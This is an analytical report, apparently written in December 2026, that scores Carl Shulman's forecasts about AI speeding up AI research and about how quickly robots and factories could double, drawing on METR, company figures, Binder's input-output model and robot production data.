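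The table applies her method to METR's four figures. It assumes that AI accounts for 80 percent of each speed-up (on a logarithmic scale) and that software accounted for between half and two-thirds of earlier progress, and it starts from Shulman's eight-month doubling time. The last column leaves out her adjustment for harder ideas.

| Capability progress, compared with before | Software progress due to AI | Software doubling time | Research uplift |
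|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest analysis) | 1.1–1.2 times | about 7 months | about 1.3 times |
| 1.4 times (all developers' models) | 1.5–1.6 times | 4.9–5.5 months | 2.1–2.6 times |
| 1.9 times (central estimate) | 2.0–2.3 times | 3.4–4.0 months | 4.0–5.5 times |
| 2.9 times (highest analysis) | 3.0–3.7 times | 2.2–2.7 months | 9–14 times |

Shulman spoke of researchers' productivity but measured it by results, as a software doubling time that falls from eight months to four, so the second and third columns are comparable with his threshold. On METR's central estimate, Anthropic has just reached his 100 percent. On the figure for all developers it has reached 50 percent, and on the lowest analysis it has reached neither level. An uplift of 10 would not put Anthropic at five times his threshold, because he treated a doubling of labour as a doubling of progress.

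The uplift of 10 is also the least secure of the three numbers. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12, but the same kind of evidence misled the developers in METR's trial. An uplift of 10 also looks hard to reach given Anthropic's own data. Patel cites the company's report that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. Even if that work took no human time, people would have to do the remaining 74 percent more than seven times as fast as before to reach an overall uplift of 10. The uplift may have been closer to 10 by October, given how steeply Claude's share was rising.

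Anthropic's safety policy sets a stricter test than Shulman's. It defines "dramatic acceleration" as a doubling of overall capability progress that is plausibly due to AI, which requires more than a doubling of software progress. Cotra thinks the company has already met this test. Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently" do so.

### OpenAI and Google

No outsider has published a similar assessment of the other leading companies, but OpenAI published some figures of its own in September 2026, which Patel cites. The top 10% of its researchers by AI use were each running about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer, and more than $7,000 worth by late August.

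These figures show a steep rise in use, but they don't measure how much faster research has become. If agents took over half of all research work and people spent the saved time on the rest, output would double, which is the top of Shulman's range. But we can't tell from spending what share of the work agents have taken over, and people also have to spend time finding the agents' failures. Agents can still add to output by running many tasks that nobody would have had time for, as Shulman replied to Patel in 2023.

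AI generates half of the new code at Google, according to a 2026 figure from its parent company, Alphabet. Like Anthropic's count of merged code, this figure measures how much code AI writes, and research may have sped up by much less than it suggests.

### Reasons for doubt

Naam (2026) took the sceptic's side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, six weeks before METR's assessment came out. The question in his title was fair, because the acceleration is hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) believes the acceleration is real, but accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. The estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 when newer internal models are included. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt,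 a researcher who follows this question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz notes that people with information from inside the AI companies had already been warning that little time was left.

A jump in progress could have other causes. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argued that competition between companies was probably the biggest force behind progress in 2025, and METR thinks factors other than AI helped late that year. METR's finding about training compute also doesn't rule out that Anthropic had more computing power for experiments, which would speed up software progress without any help from AI.

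The benchmarks are also a problem. Scores on many of Anthropic's are close to the maximum, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argues that most of the difficulty in building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model cannot game. If so, AI that is good at raising a given score would leave the hardest part to people. Patel replies that AI research already has general measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods invented for one narrow measure often work elsewhere. For example, researchers built the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation.

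Patel's reply is strong for the early stage of training, where predicting unseen text has long been a good guide to progress. It is weaker for work such as planning a research programme, which people have no agreed way to score. METR's doubling concerns well-specified tasks, so it cannot show whether progress on work that is hard to score has also accelerated.

Shulman's main claim here is that AI could add this much while still being weaker than people in some areas. None of these objections rules out a real effect at Anthropic, but together they make it too early to score that claim as "borne out."

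| Shulman's claim | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming and mathematics suit AI because feedback is fast | Borne out | Borne out |
| Creative problem-solving, as in olympiads, may not be a weak area | Borne out | Borne out |
| Cheap repeated attempts partly offset weaknesses | Borne out | Borne out |
| AI designs its own training tasks on a large scale | Partly borne out | Partly borne out |
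| AI raises research output by 50 to 100 percent before it matches people at everything | Open | Partly borne out |

### How forecasters changed their minds

METR's assessment greatly changed several people's forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) work at the AI Futures Project, which in 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the real world five months ahead of their scenario. They also forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning the point at which a company would rather have its AI and no human researchers than the world's best human team and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who of them expected the fastest progress, had given even odds of this before 2029. All of them now expect it in 2027 unless companies or governments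 deliberately slow down.

Patel changed his mind as well. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, and thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers could be a few months or a few years off. Mathematics persuaded him more than METR did. AI solved famous problems by being persistent and connecting ideas from distant fields, without asking deep new questions, and Patel thinks the same habits work in AI research. His example is the transformer, which a friend at a leading lab believes people could have invented two years earlier from existing ideas. This largely answers the objection he put to Shulman in 2023, because if breakthroughs come from combining known ideas and testing the results, a lab depends less on a few exceptional people.

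Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gave Patel the opposite view in April 2025. He and Tamay Besiroglu, whose work Shulman had cited, thought AI that could replace most workers was decades away, and doubted that research labour alone could drive an explosion without matching growth in computing power. Anthropic's results are early evidence against that view, because the pace of progress doubled without faster growth in training compute. But the acceleration has lasted only about a year, and a compute bottleneck would make it fade over time. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

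## Could robots and factories double in less than a year?

Shulman argued that once the software feedback loop had largely run its course, AI would go on to multiply robots and factories, doubling their number in less than a year at first and later in a few months. In his scenario, AI is by then far better than people at thinking work, and companies run the equivalent of hundreds of millions of researchers. No such AI exists yet, so nobody can observe the doubling, but the arithmetic behind it can still be checked.

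### From headsets to robot factories

AI could immediately take over cars, industrial robots and other machines that computers can already control. Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that there would be too few of them and that hands would be the scarcest part, so AI would rely on human hands. An untrained worker would wear a headset with a smartphone, and an AI with the same view would explain each movement. Shulman supposed that physical movement makes up about 10 percent of the work in a rich country, since even factory workers spend much of their time looking and deciding. If AI did all the thinking, the supply of manual labour could rise about tenfold.

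Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar total in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect AI to double output by making average workers nearly as good as the best, triple it by running every firm as well as the best firms, and double it again by moving office workers into manual jobs. The combined gain is twelvefold, which they round to tenfold. The threefold gain looks optimistic because a leading firm may owe part of its advantage to better machines, which workers at other firms wouldn't get from a headset.

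These workers would then convert car factories to make robots. American industry switched to military production within several years during the Second World War, without AI. Shulman said that carmakers produce over 60 million cars a year, and that the same mass of machinery would be enough for a billion human-sized robots. His arithmetic is right if a car weighs 1.5 tonnes, since 60 million cars would then weigh 90 million tonnes, or 90 kilograms for each robot.

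Converting car production to robots by mass probably overstates how many robots the factories could make, though. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that a humanoid factory makes about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, while a car factory makes about 0.1 cars. At those rates, the floor space that now produces 60 million cars would produce about 54 million humanoids, one-eighteenth of Shulman's figure. The robot estimate is based on one new factory's target, cut by 40 percent, so a mature industry might do much better.

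Prices also suggest that a robot is harder to make than the same weight of car. On Shulman's figures, the car industry earns about $2 trillion a year, or $22 per kilogram, while a 90-kilogram robot at $50,000 costs about $560 per kilogram. He said that cars were worth "somewhat less" per kilogram and that AI would remove most of the wage bill, but that saving is unlikely to close a 25-fold gap. Converting car factories would probably produce only tens of millions of robots a year, and reaching a billion would take years of further growth.

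In Shulman's last step, robots take over the work of building more robots and factories. An industry ten times the size of today's car industry could make 10 billion humanoid robots a year, and a few billion human workers would then add little to physical work. Growth would then depend on the robot doubling time, which is how long robots, factories and their supporting equipment take to produce an equal quantity of themselves.

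### Why a quick payback is not a quick doubling

Shulman began with the value of a robot's work. A factory worker might earn $50,000 a year, but a robot that matched the best workers and worked around the clock could do work worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year. If that is $200,000 to $300,000, a $50,000 robot would pay for itself in two to three months.

That is how fast a buyer gets their money back, but the robots could not double that fast. The price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of output. To double everything in one year, the robots would also have to build a second factory within the year. Spreading the factory's cost over only one year's output would raise the capital cost of each robot about tenfold.

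Shulman thought other savings would cancel this. Mass production, better designs and no longer paying people for thinking work could cut the cost of a robot tenfold or more, perhaps to $5,000 under today's conditions. He concluded that the doubling time would be less than a year, and "significantly less than a year as you get into it".

The doubling time depends heavily on the savings. Suppose half of the $50,000 pays for factories, machines and mines along the supply chain, and the other half pays for labour that AI and robots now supply almost free. With a one-year doubling, the $25,000 capital cost becomes $250,000, about as much as the robot earns in a year. The doubling time is then about a year, even without improvements in design or scale.

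Savings on capital shorten the doubling time less than they first appear to, because a faster doubling leaves each factory less time to make robots before it needs a copy. Halving the capital cost reduces the doubling time to eight or nine months, and cutting it tenfold reduces it to about four. Shulman therefore needs modest savings for a doubling time of less than a year, but most of the tenfold cut for one of a few months. The example also values the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall as robots became common.

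Benjamin Todd estimates in 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* that ten doublings of production would cut the cost of a humanoid robot from about $100,000 to $10,000, if each doubling saves 20 percent, as it did for solar energy. In other industries the saving ranges from 5 to 40 percent per doubling, and at 5 percent, ten doublings would save only 40 percent in total. The robots would also have to build more steelworks and power stations, which are much older technologies than humanoids and so have fewer easy savings left.

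### What bacteria and fruit flies add

Shulman used examples from biology to argue that nothing in physics rules out a doubling time of days. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes when they have plenty of food. Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in a day under ideal conditions, and a fruit fly can have hundreds of offspring within a few weeks. The fruit fly is the most relevant example because each new fly has a working body and a small brain.

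These organisms don't show that people or AI could build a machine economy that does the same. Bacteria start with food that something else produced, and cyanobacteria float in water that brings them what they need. As *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out, algae can't generate electricity, carry energy over long distances or form large stable structures. Shulman noted that brains grow with random connections, so nobody could copy a trained AI into one as they can with a GPU. He preferred to base his argument on ordinary robots, and his estimate of a few months doesn't use the biology.

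Davidson and Hadshar use animal doubling times to guess how fast growth could eventually become. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and they suggest that robots might end up in the same range. That estimate depends mostly on which animals they chose.

### Other ways to estimate the doubling time

For the early robots, Davidson and Hadshar use two methods that don't rely on biology. One compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they have. Better management by AI might cut that by a factor of two to four. The other method follows Shulman's. A $100,000 humanoid doing work worth $240,000 a year pays for itself in five months, but accounting for the need to build new factories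 quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years. If thinking work is free, the estimate falls to about one year.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, works from much more detailed data. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and companion tables list the equipment that each industry owns. If robots and computers replace all workers and the economy reinvests everything it makes, its fastest steady growth rate g satisfies

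x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of each industry's yearly output. A gives the materials and services each industry uses up, D gives the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment it needs for each dollar of output. A steel mill, for example, uses up ore and electricity, replaces its worn-out furnaces, and needs more furnaces to grow. Whatever output the economy has left after supplying the materials, services and replacements goes into growth.

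The calculated doubling time is about one year with American production methods from 2017. Binder's full calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds obstacles one by one. With costlier mining and energy and with construction delays, the economy doubles in about 1.2 years if factories run around the clock with normal maintenance, or in nine months if they never stop. These times rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years if some of the output goes to consumers. Without any of these obstacles, making robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time by 70 to 80 percent, for example from about 0.9 to 1.5 years if factories run around the clock with normal maintenance.

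These figures describe an economy that has already shifted towards machinery, metals and construction. Today's economy makes far more consumer goods and services, so the first doubling would be slower. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Shulman's scenario is faster, with robots outproducing human arms and legs in less than a year. On Binder's numbers, that is too fast for the whole economy, but robots alone could multiply faster because so few exist now.

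In 80,000 Hours' 2024 *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman still thought robots would pay for themselves in well under a year. He illustrated the cost of expanding quickly with the chipmaker TSMC, which had about $70 billion in revenue in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment. To pay for all of that plant and equipment out of one year's sales, TSMC would have to charge roughly two and a half times as much. Buyers could afford that if a $30,000 GPU did $100 of skilled work an hour, since the GPU would earn back its current price in 300 hours.

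The best solar panels already return the energy used to make them in about two-thirds of a year in sunny places, and Shulman thought another tenfold improvement would allow energy supply to double in about a month. *The AI Industrial Explosion* supports this as a physical possibility. It finds that a solar grid with panels that last only one year could double in a few weeks, even counting the factories. But the design relies on a type of solar cell that no company makes at scale, and robots and chips might be harder to double that quickly.

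In a study published by Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière ask how many humanoids ordinary managers and engineers could produce a year if useful ones suddenly existed. They estimate that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year three years later, and might plausibly reach 5 to 10 million.

| Estimate | Who runs production | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman, 2023 | Superhuman AI | Robots double in under a year, then in months |
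| Shulman, 2024 | Superhuman AI | Robots pay back in well under a year; energy eventually doubles in a month |
| Forethought | Superhuman AI | Robots double in about a year at first |
| Binder | AI as capable as people | Economy doubles in about a year, or under two with construction delays |
| Denain and Rivière | People | 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible after three years |

The agreement around one year is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers are connected. Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder that Shulman advised and that is now called Coefficient Giving. Binder works there now, and Davidson commented on his draft. Still, Binder used public statistics, so anyone can repeat his calculation, and his method draws little on Shulman's. His result makes a doubling time of one to two years plausible without any new technology beyond the AI and robots themselves.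 A doubling time of a few months still depends on inventions and savings that nobody has demonstrated.

### What could slow it down

Mining is about 1 percent of output, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that much poorer deposits of copper, iron and other metals would barely reduce growth. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Running everything on solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from about ten months to eighteen. One reader objected that four hours is not nearly enough, and Binder agreed, so with today's technology the doubling time would probably be longer than eighteen months.

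Sunlight and heat ultimately limit growth on Earth. Shulman put the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 10,000 times human energy use and thought people might harvest 5 or 10 percent of it. That allows roughly nine or ten doublings, or about a decade of growth at one doubling a year, before the economy has to expand into space or stop growing.

Specialised parts are a more immediate worry. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's entire output of reducers would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year. But reducer factories don't need the clean rooms that chip factories do, and a rush of demand could raise production 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

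Chips are harder to double this quickly. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be the main bottleneck, because the industry is so complex and its equipment takes so long to make. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs and that companies could build extra capacity to make up for the delays, though he said he had not studied the point in detail. His tables are in dollars, so they may not show a shortage of a machine that only one company in the world knows how to build. Shulman knew about such machines in 2023 and expected larger orders to lead to their mass production, but he did not estimate how long that would take.

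Construction also takes time. Tesla's Shanghai factory made its first trial cars eight months after construction began, while similar projects outside China usually take two years or more. Each month of waiting loses more output in a fast-growing economy, because the materials in an unfinished building could have been producing something. When Binder includes this loss, assuming equipment takes about five weeks to start work and buildings take six months, the doubling time rises from about ten months to just over a year.

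Governments could also refuse to allow the factories. Shulman answered in 2024 that some country would accept them and grow so rich that others would follow. He gave the United Arab Emirates as an example of a place that had already attracted industry by welcoming it. His argument is a good reason to doubt that regulation would stop growth permanently, but it is little help in estimating the delay. A small country would still need chips and machine tools from abroad, and the United States and its partners already restrict exports of advanced chips.

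In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed nine objections of this kind. They found explosive growth plausible once AI can broadly replace human labour, though both later doubted that research labour alone could drive an explosion. They thought most of the objections were unlikely to be decisive, but that uncertainty about regulation and physical bottlenecks ruled out high confidence.

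A sceptic in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects 10 to 20 years between a working humanoid and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. He points to Waymo, whose self-driving cars work but will still take years to deploy everywhere. His range is reasonable for human-run companies. Shulman's much shorter estimate requires AI managers to speed up building, supply and approval at once, and nobody knows yet how much of the delay comes from a lack of good management.

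### Robots since the interview

Shulman's starting figures were correct. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 553,000 new industrial robots in 2022, and carmakers built about 62 million passenger cars that year. Robot production has hardly grown since. Denain and Rivière put 2025 production at about 570,000 robotic arms and the doubling time at eight years.

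Production of humanoid robots has grown much faster, doubling every six months since 2022 to reach about 16,000 in 2025. But people build these robots, and most buyers want them for research or publicity, so this isn't an early case of the doubling Shulman described. Even if the pace held, production would take another eight years to reach a billion a year.

Shulman also said robotics lagged behind programming, and it still does. AI writes much of the code at leading AI companies. Some robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but most humanoid robots do little useful work.

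Shulman said that Elon Musk's promised humanoid, costing tens of thousands of dollars, might take "a lot longer" than Musk had claimed. In September 2022 Musk had said that Tesla's Optimus would probably cost less than $20,000 and that customers could order one in three to five years. Three years have passed, and in August 2026 Binder still described $20,000 as a price Tesla was aiming for. But the five years don't end until September 2027, so it is too early to tell whether Shulman was right. Another company, Unitree, already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500.

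| Shulman's claim | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factories make hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year | Borne out | Borne out |
| Carmakers produce over 60 million cars a year | Borne out | Borne out |
| Robotics lags behind programming | Borne out | Borne out |
| Musk's cheap humanoid may take much longer than he said | Open | Open |
| With superhuman AI, robots and factories double in less than a year | Open | Open |
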